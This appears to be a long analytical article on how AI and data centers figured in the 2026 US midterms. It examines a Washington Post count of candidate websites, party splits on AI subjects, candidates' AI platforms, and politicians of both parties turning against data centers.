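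The Washington Post did measure change in a different analysis. *Republicans and Democrats now agree on this issue*, published on 23 August 2026, examined how the tone of politicians' public statements about data centers had shifted over six months. It is easy to confuse with the website count because the two appeared nine days apart and the PBS interview covered both.

### Testing the ranking

Gizmodo's headline is about AI, but the category is "AI and data centers", and a race counts if a candidate has an entry on either subject. As a hypothetical example, if 30% of races had an entry on data centers, 20% had one on AI, and 10% had both, the combined category would reach 40%. The real gap between the two subjects may be larger, since data centers accounted for by far the largest share of the AI policies that candidates discussed. If the two were counted separately, AI might rank much lower.

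The combined label also covers a much broader subject than Israel or cryptocurrency. The Post's subtopics included children's safety, jobs, national security and the use of AI by the police and the military.

Some of the other subjects may be hard to find on a candidate's issue page because they appear under broader headings. Views on Israel may be under foreign policy, racism under civil rights, voting or policing, and manufacturing under jobs or trade. If the Post went by headings, it would have missed many of these entries, and AI's lead over race would partly reflect how campaigns organize their websites. It would also have missed some entries on AI, such as a demand in a section on utility bills that large power users pay for the electric grid. Without knowing how the Post sorted entries, we can't tell which subjects were undercounted more.

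Counting races can also reverse the order that counting candidates would give. In a hypothetical set of 100 two-candidate races, suppose only the Democrat lists AI in 40 races and both candidates list manufacturing in 30. AI leads by 40 races to 30, but manufacturing leads by 60 candidates to 40. Counting races therefore favors subjects raised mainly by one party, as AI was in August. Gizmodo describes the ranking only as one of "presence on candidate websites", which could mean a count of either races or candidates.

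Gizmodo's list of subjects that AI outranked does not include health care, immigration or the cost of living. It does include cryptocurrency, but few people expected that to dominate the midterms, so outranking it does not make AI a major issue. It is more impressive that AI came up almost as often as guns, because American candidates have argued about guns for decades and AI hardly figured in the previous election.

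But even an accurate ranking would not show how much any candidate cared. *CampaignView, a database of policy platforms and biographical narratives for congressional candidates* reports 43,465 separate platform points from House candidates, or about eight for each candidate in the database. An entry on AI may be one item in a list of that length. It could come first or last, and it could be a single sentence or a long section like El-Sayed's.

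An entry also doesn't show which side a candidate is on. Morse said that AI did not yet have Republican and Democratic positions, so you could not predict a candidate's stance from their ideology as you could on abortion or immigration. A candidate who promised to attract data centers and one who promised to ban them would both add to the same total. The count would also include a race where one candidate wrote a paragraph and the other never replied, so the phrase "a major issue in 40% of races" could misleadingly suggest a dispute between the candidates.

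### What campaign websites are good for

Political scientists have used campaign websites as evidence for more than twenty years. *Congressional Candidate Websites* (Druckman, Parkin and Kifer 2013) is a dataset on the sites of major-party House and Senate candidates from 2002 to 2006. It covers the candidates' issue positions and endorsements, and how they promoted their own image, criticized others and used the technology of the time.

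Websites appeal to researchers because candidates can raise any subject on them. In a newspaper interview the reporter chooses the questions, and a voter guide has a fixed list of topics. A website also has room for the whole agenda, while a television advertisement usually lasts 30 seconds and covers only one or two subjects that the campaign hopes will move the voters it needs. Websites are cheap enough for challengers who can't afford television, so a study of them can include races where nobody advertises.

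For the same reason, websites are a poor guide to what a campaign considers most important. An advertisement on data centers uses money and airtime that could have gone to one on health care, while a website can cover both issues. The 40% figure is therefore better evidence of what candidates were willing to discuss than of what they thought would win.

Most voters never read a House candidate's issue page. Those who do tend to follow politics already, and they include activists, reporters and donors. Some candidates may have written about AI with donors particularly in mind. In April, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported on candidates backed by AI super PACs. Many of them signaled support for AI on their websites, while most of the super PACs' own advertisements did not explicitly mention it. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate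 their spending with a candidate, so a public website is a convenient way for a campaign to inform them.

Public First Action, a group on the other side of the argument that favors AI safeguards, also called on candidates to state their positions, Axios' *AI+ Government* reported. It has ties to several super PACs, and millions of dollars were available to candidates whose answers these groups liked. A candidate who responded by adding a section on AI had a good reason even if no voter in the district had asked about it.

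Campaigns also began to write for chatbots, which may look up candidates' websites when voters ask them to compare the candidates in a race. WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026) described campaigns that were starting to add question-and-answer pages and expand brief policy positions for this purpose. A campaign that wants a chatbot to find its position on every subject has a reason to list more subjects. That would raise the totals for guns and manufacturing as well as AI, so it would not explain AI's place in the ranking, but it would inflate 2026 percentages relative to those from 2018 or 2022.

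### Edited and AI-written pages

Campaign websites also change during the year, particularly after a candidate wins the primary and needs to appeal to different voters. In late August, *Trump looks at Republican midterm hopes and has a message for voters* (Peoples and Colvin, 2026) identified at least half a dozen Republican congressional candidates who had played down their ties to Trump. Eric Flores, running in South Texas, replaced "Support President Trump's agenda", the second priority on his homepage, with "Lower the cost of living". Carlos De La Cruz, also in Texas, changed "Trump conservative" to "proven conservative" at the top of his site but kept the old label on his biography page.

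The De La Cruz example shows how much can depend on which page a researcher opens. It can also be hard to tell whether a change to a website means anything. A large picture of Trump with Marty O'Donnell, a candidate in Nevada, disappeared from O'Donnell's website over the summer. His campaign said this was part of the standard rotation of its opening page.

None of these edits concerned AI, and Peoples and Colvin note that candidates of both parties typically adjust their messages after primaries. But when the Post published its count, some nominees had been campaigning for the general election since March, and others had won their primaries only days before. A Democrat who had written about data centers to win over primary voters might since have shortened the section, and a Republican who had left data centers out might have added one. Public opinion was also moving, which gave candidates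 good reason to revisit the subject. A count of the same websites in May or October could give a noticeably different percentage.

Late in the campaign, a New York Times report on AI-written text on candidates' websites also raised doubt about who had written these pages. Political Wire's *Candidate Websites Are Filled with AI-Written Text* (2026) quotes the 29 October report as finding that "money-strapped campaigns, eager for shortcuts" had quickly adopted AI tools, often without the candidates speaking publicly about it. The notice does not give the number of websites involved or explain how the Times identified the text. Both details matter because AI-detection software makes mistakes and politicians used stock phrases long before chatbots existed.

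Other reporting makes wide use of AI plausible. The 51st reported in *How D.C.'s political campaigns are (and aren't) using AI* that campaigns used it for research, writing, slogans and translation before the June primary in Washington, D.C. The Post found in campaign finance disclosures that 39 congressional candidates paid for an OpenAI subscription during the election cycle, according to Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026). That is a small fraction of everyone who ran, but it is a minimum because it leaves out free accounts, other companies' chatbots and the tools that hired consultants use.

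AI-written text makes a campaign website a weaker record of what candidates say in their own words. A campaign that asks a chatbot for a complete issue page can get a section on AI as easily as one on schools, and that section may reflect what such pages usually contain more than what the candidate has heard from voters. There is no evidence that this inflated the 40% figure. The campaign still chose to publish the text, so opponents and reporters could fairly hold the candidate to it.

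### The case for taking the count seriously

Adding a subject to a campaign website takes little effort, but that is as true of manufacturing, which both parties have known how to write about for decades, as it is of data centers. It therefore cannot explain why AI and data centers came out ahead of manufacturing. The broad label and the way the Post sorted the text might explain some of the lead, but it would be a strange coincidence if they explained all of it just when opposition to data centers was rising so fast.

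An entry also carried some political risk because it gave opponents something to quote. Data centers divided Democrats from building trades unions, and a Republican who criticized them could end up at odds with Trump. A candidate who preferred to avoid the subject could leave it off the page, which was much less awkward than refusing to answer a question at a debate.

The count's breadth is also a strength. News coverage concentrated on the places with the loudest arguments, such as Box Elder County and southeastern Michigan. Advertising depends heavily on where there is money to spend. Polls can show that people dislike data centers, but not whether politicians have noticed. A candidate in a safe, low-budget and obscure race could appear in the Post's count as easily as a Senate nominee could, and the Post found the subject in nearly every state. Even if only about a fifth of candidates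 had entries, that would be a lot for such a new subject.

The other 60% of races are more informative because a website entry costs little. A candidate who did not advertise on data centers may have lacked the money, but almost anyone with a website can add a paragraph about them. Some candidates who left the subject out may have been avoiding a fight with a union or a donor, and the Post may have missed entries under other headings. Still, by mid-August, after the defeats in Utah and although polls showed majorities opposed local data centers, the Post found no entry from any candidate in most races.

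## What Democratic and Republican candidates said about AI

The Washington Post also sorted candidates' entries on AI into narrower subjects and compared the two parties. Gizmodo reported a pair of percentages for each of seven subjects. The last column here shows the first percentage divided by the second.

| Subject | Democrats | Republicans | Democrats for every Republican |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad AI harms | 90% | 10% | 9.0 |
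| Data centers | 84% | 16% | 5.3 |
| Use of AI by the police and military | 77% | 23% | 3.3 |
| Safety of children | 76% | 24% | 3.2 |
| Jobs | 72% | 28% | 2.6 |
| Broad AI benefits | 70% | 30% | 2.3 |
| China and national security | 24% | 76% | 0.3 |

Gizmodo wrote that Democrats who made AI an issue spoke about broad harms "90% of the time, as opposed to 10% for Republicans", and worded the other pairs of percentages the same way. A reader would naturally take this to mean that 90% of those Democrats and 10% of the Republicans raised broad harms.

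The 84 and 16 for data centers almost certainly mean that 84% of the candidates who mentioned them were Democrats and 16% were Republicans, not that 84% of Democrats and 16% of Republicans mentioned them. All seven pairs of figures add up to 100, as shares of a single total always do. Rates for two separate groups have no reason to add up to 100. If 60% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans mentioned jobs, for example, the total would be 110.

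Gizmodo's wording also conflicts with Desjardins and Anderson's finding that data centers were by far the largest AI subject. If the wording were right, 90% of the Democrats with AI entries would have raised broad harms and 84% would have raised data centers, compared with 10% and 16% of the Republicans. Since most of the entries came from Democrats, broad harms would have been a more common subject than data centers.

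### Why "benefits 70/30" does not make Democrats the optimists

A party's share of all data center mentions can differ greatly from the percentage of its candidates who mention them. In a hypothetical example, 100 Democrats and 30 Republicans have AI sections on their websites, and 63 of the Democrats and 12 of the Republicans mention data centers. Democrats would account for 84% of the mentions, as in the Post's data, and Republicans for 16%. But 40% of the Republicans would have mentioned data centers, compared with 63% of the Democrats, so the 16% share would greatly understate these Republicans' interest.

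The mistake matters most for "broad AI benefits", where Gizmodo's wording makes Democrats look more than twice as likely to praise the technology. If 21 of the 100 hypothetical Democrats and 9 of the 30 Republicans mentioned benefits, Democrats would supply 70% of the mentions, but Republicans would be more likely to bring benefits up (30% versus 21%). Democrats make up 77% of the candidates with AI sections in this example, so Republicans raise a subject at a higher rate whenever Democrats account for less than 77% of its mentions. Neither Gizmodo nor the PBS segment gives the real proportion of Democrats among candidates with AI entries, which is needed to convert the Post's pairs of figures into rates.

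Nine Democrats mentioned broad harms from AI for every Republican who did, but only 2.3 Democrats mentioned benefits for every Republican who did. Dividing 9 by 2.3 shows that, relative to how often they mentioned benefits, Democrats mentioned harms almost four times as often as Republicans did. This result does not depend on how many candidates each party had. It supports what Morse told PBS, that Democrats in general were "much more negative on A.I." One of her examples was their dislike of AI slop, the low-quality text and images that people mass-produce with AI tools.

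On China and national security, Gizmodo's wording probably makes the parties look closer than they were. About three times as many Republicans as Democrats raised the subject, even though far more Democrats wrote about AI. In the invented example, the 76/24 split would mean 19 Republicans and 6 Democrats, or rates of 63% for Republicans and 6% for Democrats. Morse summarized the Republican message as a need to beat China in the AI race and be first in the world.

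The pairs of percentages don't show how common each subject was. A 90/10 split could come from ten candidates or several hundred, so broad harms may top the table and still be a minor subject.

### Democratic platforms

Gizmodo used El-Sayed's AI plan as its example of the Democratic approach. His campaign, Abdul for Senate, published the plan in June 2026, and its announcement, *Dr. Abdul El-Sayed Announces AI Policy Platform* (2026), puts the number of proposals at 22. The full text, *First, Do No Harm* (2026), is mostly about who should control the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. Under the plan, the public would appoint or elect a majority of each company's board, and Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta would have to give up controlling interests in AI developers.

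El-Sayed also supported a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders to transfer half the equity in the largest AI companies to the public and pay every American an annual dividend. Gizmodo wrongly described this part of the plan as "private ownership". His plan would also tax automation to pay for education, longer unemployment benefits and wage insurance, which covers part of the lost pay when a displaced worker takes a lower-paying job. He justified the tax by recalling what automation had done to Michigan's auto industry in the 1980s.

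The last part of the plan, on safety, would require a federal agency modeled on the Food and Drug Administration to evaluate frontier models before companies could release them. Independent testers would try to get the models to deceive and manipulate. Companies would have to meet standards for interpretability, the ability to work out why a model gave a particular answer. AI that helps build other AI would face the same safety review as the models it produces. El-Sayed also wanted a treaty that would cover any model trained with more than a set amount of computing and include the authority to pause dangerous development. He later called for a pause in advanced AI development, according to Common Dreams' *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause*.

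El-Sayed's plan also helps explain how Democrats could account for 70% of the mentions of AI's benefits. He wrote that AI might help with problems from cancer to climate change, then warned that it could "destroy us economically, socially, politically, and physically". A researcher could reasonably count that passage under both benefits and harms, even though El-Sayed was among the industry's harshest critics in any Senate race.

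The plan mentions data centers only by referring to the separate conditions he had published in January. Abdul for Senate's *Terms of Engagement for Data Centers* (2026) sets out eight of them. Data centers would have to pay for their own energy, use closed-loop cooling, which recirculates water, and create the jobs they promised or face penalties. They could not make the power supply less reliable or give utilities a way to avoid clean energy laws. Communities would get a say in approvals and binding agreements on local benefits, and every agreement would include penalties. None of these conditions depends on what the computers do, so they would apply nearly as well to other large industrial sites, such as aluminum smelters.

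Bores, a member of the New York assembly, addressed AI and data centers in the same plan. He had a master's degree in computer science and had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, a New York law on the safety of frontier models. Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026) summarized his proposals under five headings, only one of which was about data centers. That part of the plan would protect residents from rate increases and make private companies pay for grid upgrades.

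The other four headings were about AI itself and its effects. For children, Bores proposed age verification, parental consent and safety requirements for chatbots. He wanted a national data privacy law and penalties for malicious deepfakes, which are fabricated but realistic images, audio or video of a person. Companies would report how AI was changing the jobs they offered, and independent testers would examine powerful models. He also proposed an "AI dividend". In April he said that a tax on AI use, public stakes in AI companies and changes to the tax code could fund it, according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026).

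Bores wanted much more regulation than the industry's allies did, but he did not want to stop AI. He complained that some people on the right "just want to let it rip" and that some on the left wanted to undo it. He lost the Democratic primary in June (Frazier, Bores and Rozenshtein, 2026, *The Politics and Politicking of AI with Assemblymember Alex Bores*). If the Post counted only candidates still running in August, it left out his AI platform, one of the most detailed of the year.

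Other Democrats concentrated on families. McMorrow combined her limits on chatbots with a ban on cellphones in classrooms. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic strategist, told Axios that candidates were responding to parents' worries about screen time and mental health. But McMorrow had also met researchers at AI companies, who described risks to jobs and even to human existence, according to Transformer's *Do voters care about existential AI risks?*

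Colin Allred, a former congressman running for the House in Texas, had a chatbot on his website that played the part of his puppy, and one of its suggested questions was about his plans for AI. According to The Texas Tribune, the answer listed a federal framework that would leave state AI laws in place and investment in renewable energy for data centers. It also included export controls on semiconductors to win the AI race with China, a subject the Post found mostly on Republican websites.

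### Republican platforms

Ashley Hinson, a member of Congress running for the Senate in Iowa, made the argument about China at length. In the op-ed *Congress needs to ensure that the AI future belongs to our kids*, which her campaign posted on its website in March, Hinson (2026) accused Democrats of fear-mongering and warned that heavy regulation would let China take the lead. But she also proposed stronger enforcement of the rules that keep advanced chips out of China, asked whether those rules went far enough, and called for investment in training workers.

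Hinson argued for AI on local as well as military grounds. She wrote that Iowa farmers were using it to decide how much fertilizer and weed killer to apply, and that data centers were bringing jobs and tax revenue to rural communities. The op-ed touches on at least four of the Post's subjects: national security, jobs, data centers and broad benefits. But it was on her campaign's news page, so a count limited to issue pages would not have included it.

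In Texas, several Republican candidates for the House discussed AI on their websites. Jessica Steinmann, the nominee in the 8th district, wanted to cut regulations to ensure American dominance over China. Jace Yarbrough, running in the 32nd, listed beating China on AI investment and development as a priority. He told The Texas Tribune that energy production would decide the AI race with China and that the government should make it easier for fossil fuel companies to get permits.

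Carlos De La Cruz, in the 35th district, proposed different policies for the same race. According to the campaign text on BallotReady's voter information page *Carlos De La Cruz*, he wanted stronger export controls on advanced chips, protection for sensitive data and better security at frontier AI labs. Securing the labs would make it harder for foreign governments to steal American models, but it would also place demands on AI companies. De La Cruz was therefore closer to Allred, a Democrat, than to Steinmann on at least part of the subject.

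Other Republicans treated the technology industry as an opponent. In February, Axios' *AI's populist moment* (2026) described some of them as focusing on energy costs and disruption to the workforce. By August, Chuck Gray, a congressional candidate in Wyoming, was presenting himself as his state's only protector against tech billionaires, according to *Hated big tech* (2026) in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio. The article also reported that Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general and Senate candidate, had investigated technology companies over their effects on children and over chatbots that give medical and psychological advice. Republicans made only 24% of the mentions of child safety, but the subject clearly had support in the party.

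### Did either party have a line?

These platforms mostly support Morse's view that neither party had a fixed line on AI. Some Republicans wanted fewer rules for AI companies, while others wanted tighter security at their labs or protection from the companies' owners. Among Democrats, Bores wanted to test powerful models, while El-Sayed also wanted the public to own half of the companies that made them.

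Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) found that politicians in both parties liked to invoke the AI race with China but used it to justify very different policies. At a House hearing on the subject, Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, warned that the United States was close to losing because China was building coal-fired power plants. Allred wanted to win the same race with renewable energy and chip controls. The Post's 76/24 split therefore shows which party raised national security more, but not which policies either party wanted.

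Data centers are the main exception to Morse's account. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) drew on a scorecard that used votes and public statements to rate every member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). The party averages were close on safety, jobs and the economy, regulation, and national security, but on data centers Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

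The scorecard covers members of Congress and leaves out most challengers, so it doesn't directly test the findings from the websites. An older vote or statement could also keep a member's score high after he had begun to criticize data centers. And party averages can be close when members of each party disagree widely among themselves, as they would without a party line. Still, by the autumn one could reasonably guess that a Democrat was more critical of data centers than a Republican, but guessing where either stood on testing AI models was much riskier.

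### AI itself, or buildings and bills

Most of the detailed platforms focused on dangerous AI models, lost jobs and foreign rivals rather than data centers. El-Sayed's June plan had no proposals on where data centers are built or on electric bills, and Bores gave those issues one of his five headings. Hinson spent far more of her op-ed on China than on Iowa's data centers. In *AI Safety*, an issue page on his campaign website, Elijah Manley describes rules for companies that earn more than $500 million a year from AI and calls testing their most powerful systems "a basic federal responsibility".

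But the Post found that data centers were by far the largest AI subject on candidates' websites. Reporters probably wrote about the detailed AI platforms because they were unusual. Writing a policy on testing frontier models takes some expertise, or at least some advice, while a candidate can promise that data centers will pay for their own power without knowing anything about AI. So the typical statement behind the 40% figure was probably more like El-Sayed's January terms than his June plan, though usually much shorter.

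No published figure shows how many of the counted races had only a data center entry, and the proportion probably differed between the parties. Data centers were a heavily Democratic subject, so Democrats who raised "AI and data centers" on their websites would often have meant utility bills, water and land, while Republicans were more likely to mean China. The subjects could overlap. When Paxton released a data center plan in August, The Texas Tribune reported that it targeted Chinese interests and was in line with a wider Republican effort to reframe the race around national security.

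Some Democrats with broader AI plans still campaigned mainly on data centers. Hong called her AI program for Wisconsin "Control-Alt-Delete". In July she told a group of voters in Milwaukee why she wanted to rein in AI. Semafor's *Progressives' Midwest insurgency is powered by the growing data center backlash* quoted her as saying that hers was the only campaign supporting a moratorium, and that the state was missing out on about $2 billion because of its tax exemption for data centers.

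## Candidates of both parties turn against data centers, August to October 2026

The Washington Post published its website count while positions on data centers were shifting faster than at any other time in the campaign. During August, governors who had courted the industry began to restrict it, and candidates who had welcomed data centers began attacking their opponents for welcoming them. The Post counted an entry on a candidate's issue page the same way before and after such a reversal.

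### Texas and Michigan

In November 2025, Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, boasted that Google's $40 billion investment made his state "the epicenter of AI development". Texas also offered some of the country's most generous tax incentives for data centers, according to Axios' *Gov. Greg Abbott calls for broad data center rules* (2026). Abbott began to change course in 2026. On 10 June he told state energy officials to take up rules to protect Texans from higher electric bills, and he later called for an end to some of the tax incentives.

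On 3 August Abbott ordered an audit of every data center waiting to connect to the state's main power grid, and said no project could move forward until the audit was complete. Developers must disclose their sources of power and water, any public money they receive or expect, who owns the project, and what they will do about noise and traffic, according to the Office of the Texas Governor in *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). A project that does not comply will not get a connection. Existing data centers can operate as before, according to the law firm Linklaters.

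Desjardins and Anderson described this as the country's second statewide pause on data center construction, after New York's. Abbott stopped only the approval of grid connections, and only until the audit ends. He also had a reason unrelated to the election, since developers often request power for projects they never build and grid planners need to know which ones are real. Companies had asked to connect about 474 gigawatts of new demand, more than five times the grid's record peak, with roughly 90% of it for data centers.

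Abbott blamed the companies for his change of position, saying they had not worked with the state or local governments and had "dug their own graves". His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the change an "election time political ploy". In one of her advertisements, someone asks a chatbot why their electric bill is going up, and the chatbot answers that Abbott and data centers are to blame.

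In Michigan, Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate, had supported building data centers. At a news conference in Detroit on 20 August, he said, "I think we need to take a pause, probably", so that people's questions could be answered. *Republican Mike Rogers backs Michigan data center moratorium* (Cama, 2026) reports that he then told The Detroit News he meant a one-year moratorium in Michigan, not a national ban. State policymakers would have to approve the moratorium, so Rogers would have no vote on it as a senator.

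Rogers's opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, had called for state and federal moratoriums days before winning the Democratic primary. Rogers wanted a pause to last a year, while El-Sayed wanted it to last until there were federal rules.

The Republican shift was less complete in Michigan's 7th district, where William Lawrence was challenging Representative Tom Barrett. On 18 August Barrett campaigned with Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, who called a broad moratorium "kind of a dangerous prospect right now". The next day Barrett began airing an advertisement saying he had voted against his own party to keep tax dollars from data centers. Lawrence called it "outrageous" and said voters would not accept half measures, according to *The data center backlash bursts into the midterms* (2026), a New York Times story in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

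### Pennsylvania, Illinois and Wisconsin

Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, said in June 2025 that he was "proud" of Amazon's plan to spend $20 billion on data centers in the state, which he described as the largest private investment in Pennsylvania's history. On 18 August 2026 he signed an executive order with new rules for authorizing and developing data centers, which he called the "strictest guardrails in the nation". He has also revoked fast-track approval for new data centers, according to *The GOP'S Data Center Panic* (Elliott, 2026).

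Shapiro's Republican opponent, Stacy Garrity, went further and backed a temporary moratorium, although she had said in January that Pennsylvania should welcome more data centers. Both candidates had supported data centers within the past 14 months, but her advertisement accused Shapiro of putting "data centers in our backyards", and his called her the "number one fan of data centers".

The position of J.B. Pritzker, the Democratic governor of Illinois, is less clear. Morse told PBS that Pritzker used to praise data centers and had since "changed his tune", but she did not describe a new policy. In June, a Sierra Club organizer told a Michigan state board that Illinois had paused its data center subsidies, according to The Livingston Post's *Michigan lawmakers, local officials and residents renew push* (2026). Such a pause makes a state less attractive to developers but does not stop them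 from building.

In Wisconsin's race for governor, the Republican, Tom Tiffany, attacked his opponent as "Data Center David Crowley". A few months earlier Tiffany had called data centers "exciting new technology", but he now wanted to repeal the state's tax incentives. Crowley favored restrictions and local choice, and told Elliott that data centers "are not all created equal". Neither candidate supported a moratorium.

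In races where both candidates promised to be tough on data centers, voters angry about the centers had less reason to prefer one candidate over the other.

### Sincerity

On 20 August, Common Dreams' *GOP Accused of Trying to 'Pull Wool Over the Eyes'* (2026) reported that critics accused Republicans of misleading the public with their new position. Republicans had particular reason to worry because many projects were in rural areas and small towns, where the party usually wins easily. Zac McCrary, a Democratic pollster, saw a rare chance for his party to gain votes there.

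But Democrats had also moved with the polls. Shapiro said he changed his policy because he had "heard loud and clear from the people of Pennsylvania", which is a legitimate reason but also a convenient one in an election year. Motives are hard to establish from such statements, so it is easier to compare how the politicians used the powers they had. Abbott and Shapiro imposed restrictions that applied before anyone voted and somewhat hurt their standing with the industry, while Rogers and Garrity made promises. Even the governors' orders don't prove a lasting change of mind, since Abbott can let projects resume when the audit ends and a governor can withdraw an executive order.

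Critics also doubted the candidates because of their donors. In Texas, Hinojosa and James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate, accused their Republican opponents of taking money from data center interests while supporting expansion. Semafor's *Republicans scramble to remake their stance on data centers* reports that Byron Donalds, the Republican nominee for governor of Florida, also faced criticism over donations from tech companies before he adopted the positions of the outgoing governor, Ron DeSantis.

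### What politicians posted online

For the Post's second analysis, published on 23 August, reporter Jeremy Merrill looked beyond these well-known cases and estimated how positive or negative politicians' newsletters and social media posts were about data centers. The published accounts of his work agree that both parties became more negative, but differ on which party was harsher and when Republicans turned against data centers.

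Morse told PBS on 26 August that Merrill had "just found" Republicans to be more negative than positive, following the Democrats, and confirmed that the change had come in the last few weeks. Brookings wrote that candidates' posts from 2024 to 2026 had gone from mostly positive to significantly negative, and that Republicans were more negative than Democrats. FlowingData, a site about statistics and data visualization, dated the Republican change to the beginning of 2026 and said that, judging by the Post's chart, Republicans might be turning more positive again. None of these accounts gives figures that would settle the disagreement.

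An average of this kind can also become more negative without any politician changing sides. If supporters of data centers stop mentioning them, critics will write a larger share of the remaining posts. Abbott, Rogers and Shapiro did change what they said, but the accounts of Merrill's analysis do not separate the effect of such reversals from that of other politicians going silent.

### The case for building

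President Trump kept defending data centers as Republican candidates backed away from them. "Communities that don't take a data center, they're making a mistake," he said in an August interview. He argued that they bring "tremendous income", but told reporters that "if a Republican's against the data center, that's OK with me", according to the Washington Examiner's *GOP gives candidates room to break on data centers*. His tolerance of dissent made it easier for Republicans to change position without seeming disloyal, but his enthusiasm for data centers made the change less convincing to voters.

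Trump has often argued that the United States needs data centers to stay ahead in AI, and that China therefore has an interest in blocking them. RealClearPolitics' *Data Center Backlash Becomes September Surprise* reported that he had hinted at foreign influence behind the backlash. China would plausibly benefit from slower construction, but that motive doesn't show that foreign campaigns changed many minds. Residents also had their own complaints about bills, water and land.

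Trump's message also met resistance from the right. NOTUS's *Trump's Call to 'Let Data Reign' Clashes with Republicans' Caution* cited a July Fox News survey in which 60% of Republicans opposed a data center in their area. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a former Republican member of Congress, wished the party luck in winning the midterms "now that MAGA means mass data centers".

Donalds tried to satisfy both supporters and opponents of data centers. He had mocked the opponents and said, "There ain't no bans coming." Then, in his primary, he spent more than $2 million on one advertisement that promised to "protect" Florida from data centers that "jack up utility rates". Elliott called the shift a "stunning reversal", but his tone changed more than his policy. Donalds still told voters, "You don't need a yearlong moratorium," and argued that the state could have the economic benefits while lawmakers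 worked out how to address people's concerns. In May, DeSantis had signed a law that lets communities reject data centers and keeps the centers' costs off consumers' bills. Donalds could therefore oppose a statewide ban and still say, as he did in Naples, that he didn't want a data center near anyone's home.

His Democratic opponent, David Jolly, wanted a moratorium until the state could study the full effects. The two disagreed partly about what the state would lose from a year's delay. A temporary ban may permanently drive away some projects if developers can easily build elsewhere, but developers who badly need the state's land and power are more likely to wait.

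The industry responded by offering communities better terms. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon had signed Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary promise to pay for the power generation and grid upgrades their projects require. Industry officials told Axios that they would win the argument locally, with job training, community funds and promises to cover the cost of water and power. Local benefits did matter to supporters of data centers, about two-thirds of whom cited the local economy in Gallup's survey, according to McDowell News' *Data center politics*. But those supporters were a small minority, and residents who had already seen officials approve projects in secret found it hard to trust a company's promise.

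### The Ohio Senate race

In Ohio, the Senate campaign came to revolve around Jon Husted's record on data centers. Husted, the Republican incumbent, was running to complete the term that JD Vance had left to become vice president. His Democratic opponent, Sherrod Brown, had lost Ohio's other Senate seat in 2024. As lieutenant governor, Husted had supported tax breaks for data centers and encouraged towns to build them. The tax break cost about $540 million in 2024, four times the projected $136 million, and 11 times the initial projection in 2025, according to Ohio Department of Taxation figures that The Livingston Post reported.

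Brown spent millions of dollars over the summer on advertisements that called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". *Sherrod Brown aims to court anti-data center voters* (Parks, 2026) reported two new advertisements on 20 July. In another advertisement, the narrator said that Husted had "force-fed the massive energy-sucking facilities" to the state. WCPO's *Leaked memo about data centers shows GOP worried* confirmed that Husted had helped bring many data centers to Ohio. Governor Mike DeWine, under whom Husted had served, defended them as valuable to the state's economy and said that people who complained about data centers often didn't realize they used them every day.

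Husted denied that he had changed position, saying in an interview cited by MPR News that "it's not really a shift" because he had always tried to hold the companies accountable. His earlier statements give this some support. In February, months before Brown's summer campaign, he said that data centers should produce their own electricity and recycle their water. Brown replied that Husted could have imposed such conditions when he helped lead the state. In August, *Ohio's U.S. Senate candidates recalibrate their stances on data centers* (Donaldson, 2026) described both men as adjusting their positions.

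#### The Republican committee's memo

The National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republican senators, sent leading AI companies a private one-page memo about the race, titled "Ohio Data Center Risk" and dated 18 August. Axios' *GOP issues stark warning to AI companies* (2026) revealed it the next day.

The committee called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck" and Brown's "de facto opponent". It wrote that Brown was using the issue "because it works". It warned that if Husted lost and data centers got the blame, politicians across the country would "not go near the next one". It wanted the companies to win the public over by explaining who gains from a data center, who bears the cost and why a town should welcome one. The New York Times read this as a plea for the industry to pay for an advertising campaign.

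The memo is good evidence that Republican strategists took the issue seriously, because they privately admitted that something their president promoted was hurting one of their senators. But they were also asking rich companies for help, so they had a reason to emphasize data centers over Husted's other problems. Blaming the industry's "toxic brand" also deflected blame from Husted and the committee. The committee called the race a dead heat, while a Fox News poll from the previous week had Brown ahead by 8 points.

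People in both parties criticized the request. A Republican operative told Axios that groups such as the committee should stop trying to "shake down" tech companies and spend the money they had already raised. Kathy Hochul, the Democratic governor of New York, called the appeal "tone deaf" and said it was not the Senate's role to tell companies how to market their products. But Chamath Palihapitiya, a venture capitalist, agreed with the committee that the industry had sold itself badly and called the situation "a powder keg".

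#### Husted's bill

Sen. Jon Husted's main answer to Brown was the Ratepayer Protection Act, which he introduced on 20 July. State regulators would have to consider making customers that need at least 100 megawatts, such as large data centers, pay the full cost of the power plants, transmission lines and other equipment needed to serve them. These customers would also give financial guarantees, as Husted's office explained in *Husted leads bill to protect Americans from footing the bill* (2026). If a data center shuts down early, households and other remaining customers could otherwise have to pay for the equipment built to serve it.

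The weakness was that regulators would only have to "consider" changes. They would have one year to begin the process and two years to finish it, and could then decide to change nothing.

The House passed its version by 417 to 3 in mid-September. Husted immediately asked the Senate to approve it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, and one objected. Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026) called the bill Congress's first real attempt to address voters' anger over data centers.

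On 30 September, in one of the Senate's last votes before the election, Republican leaders tried again to take up the voluntary ratepayer protection bill. They needed 60 votes and got 57, with 43 against. According to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026), four Democrats voted in favor: Maggie Hassan, Amy Klobuchar, Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock.

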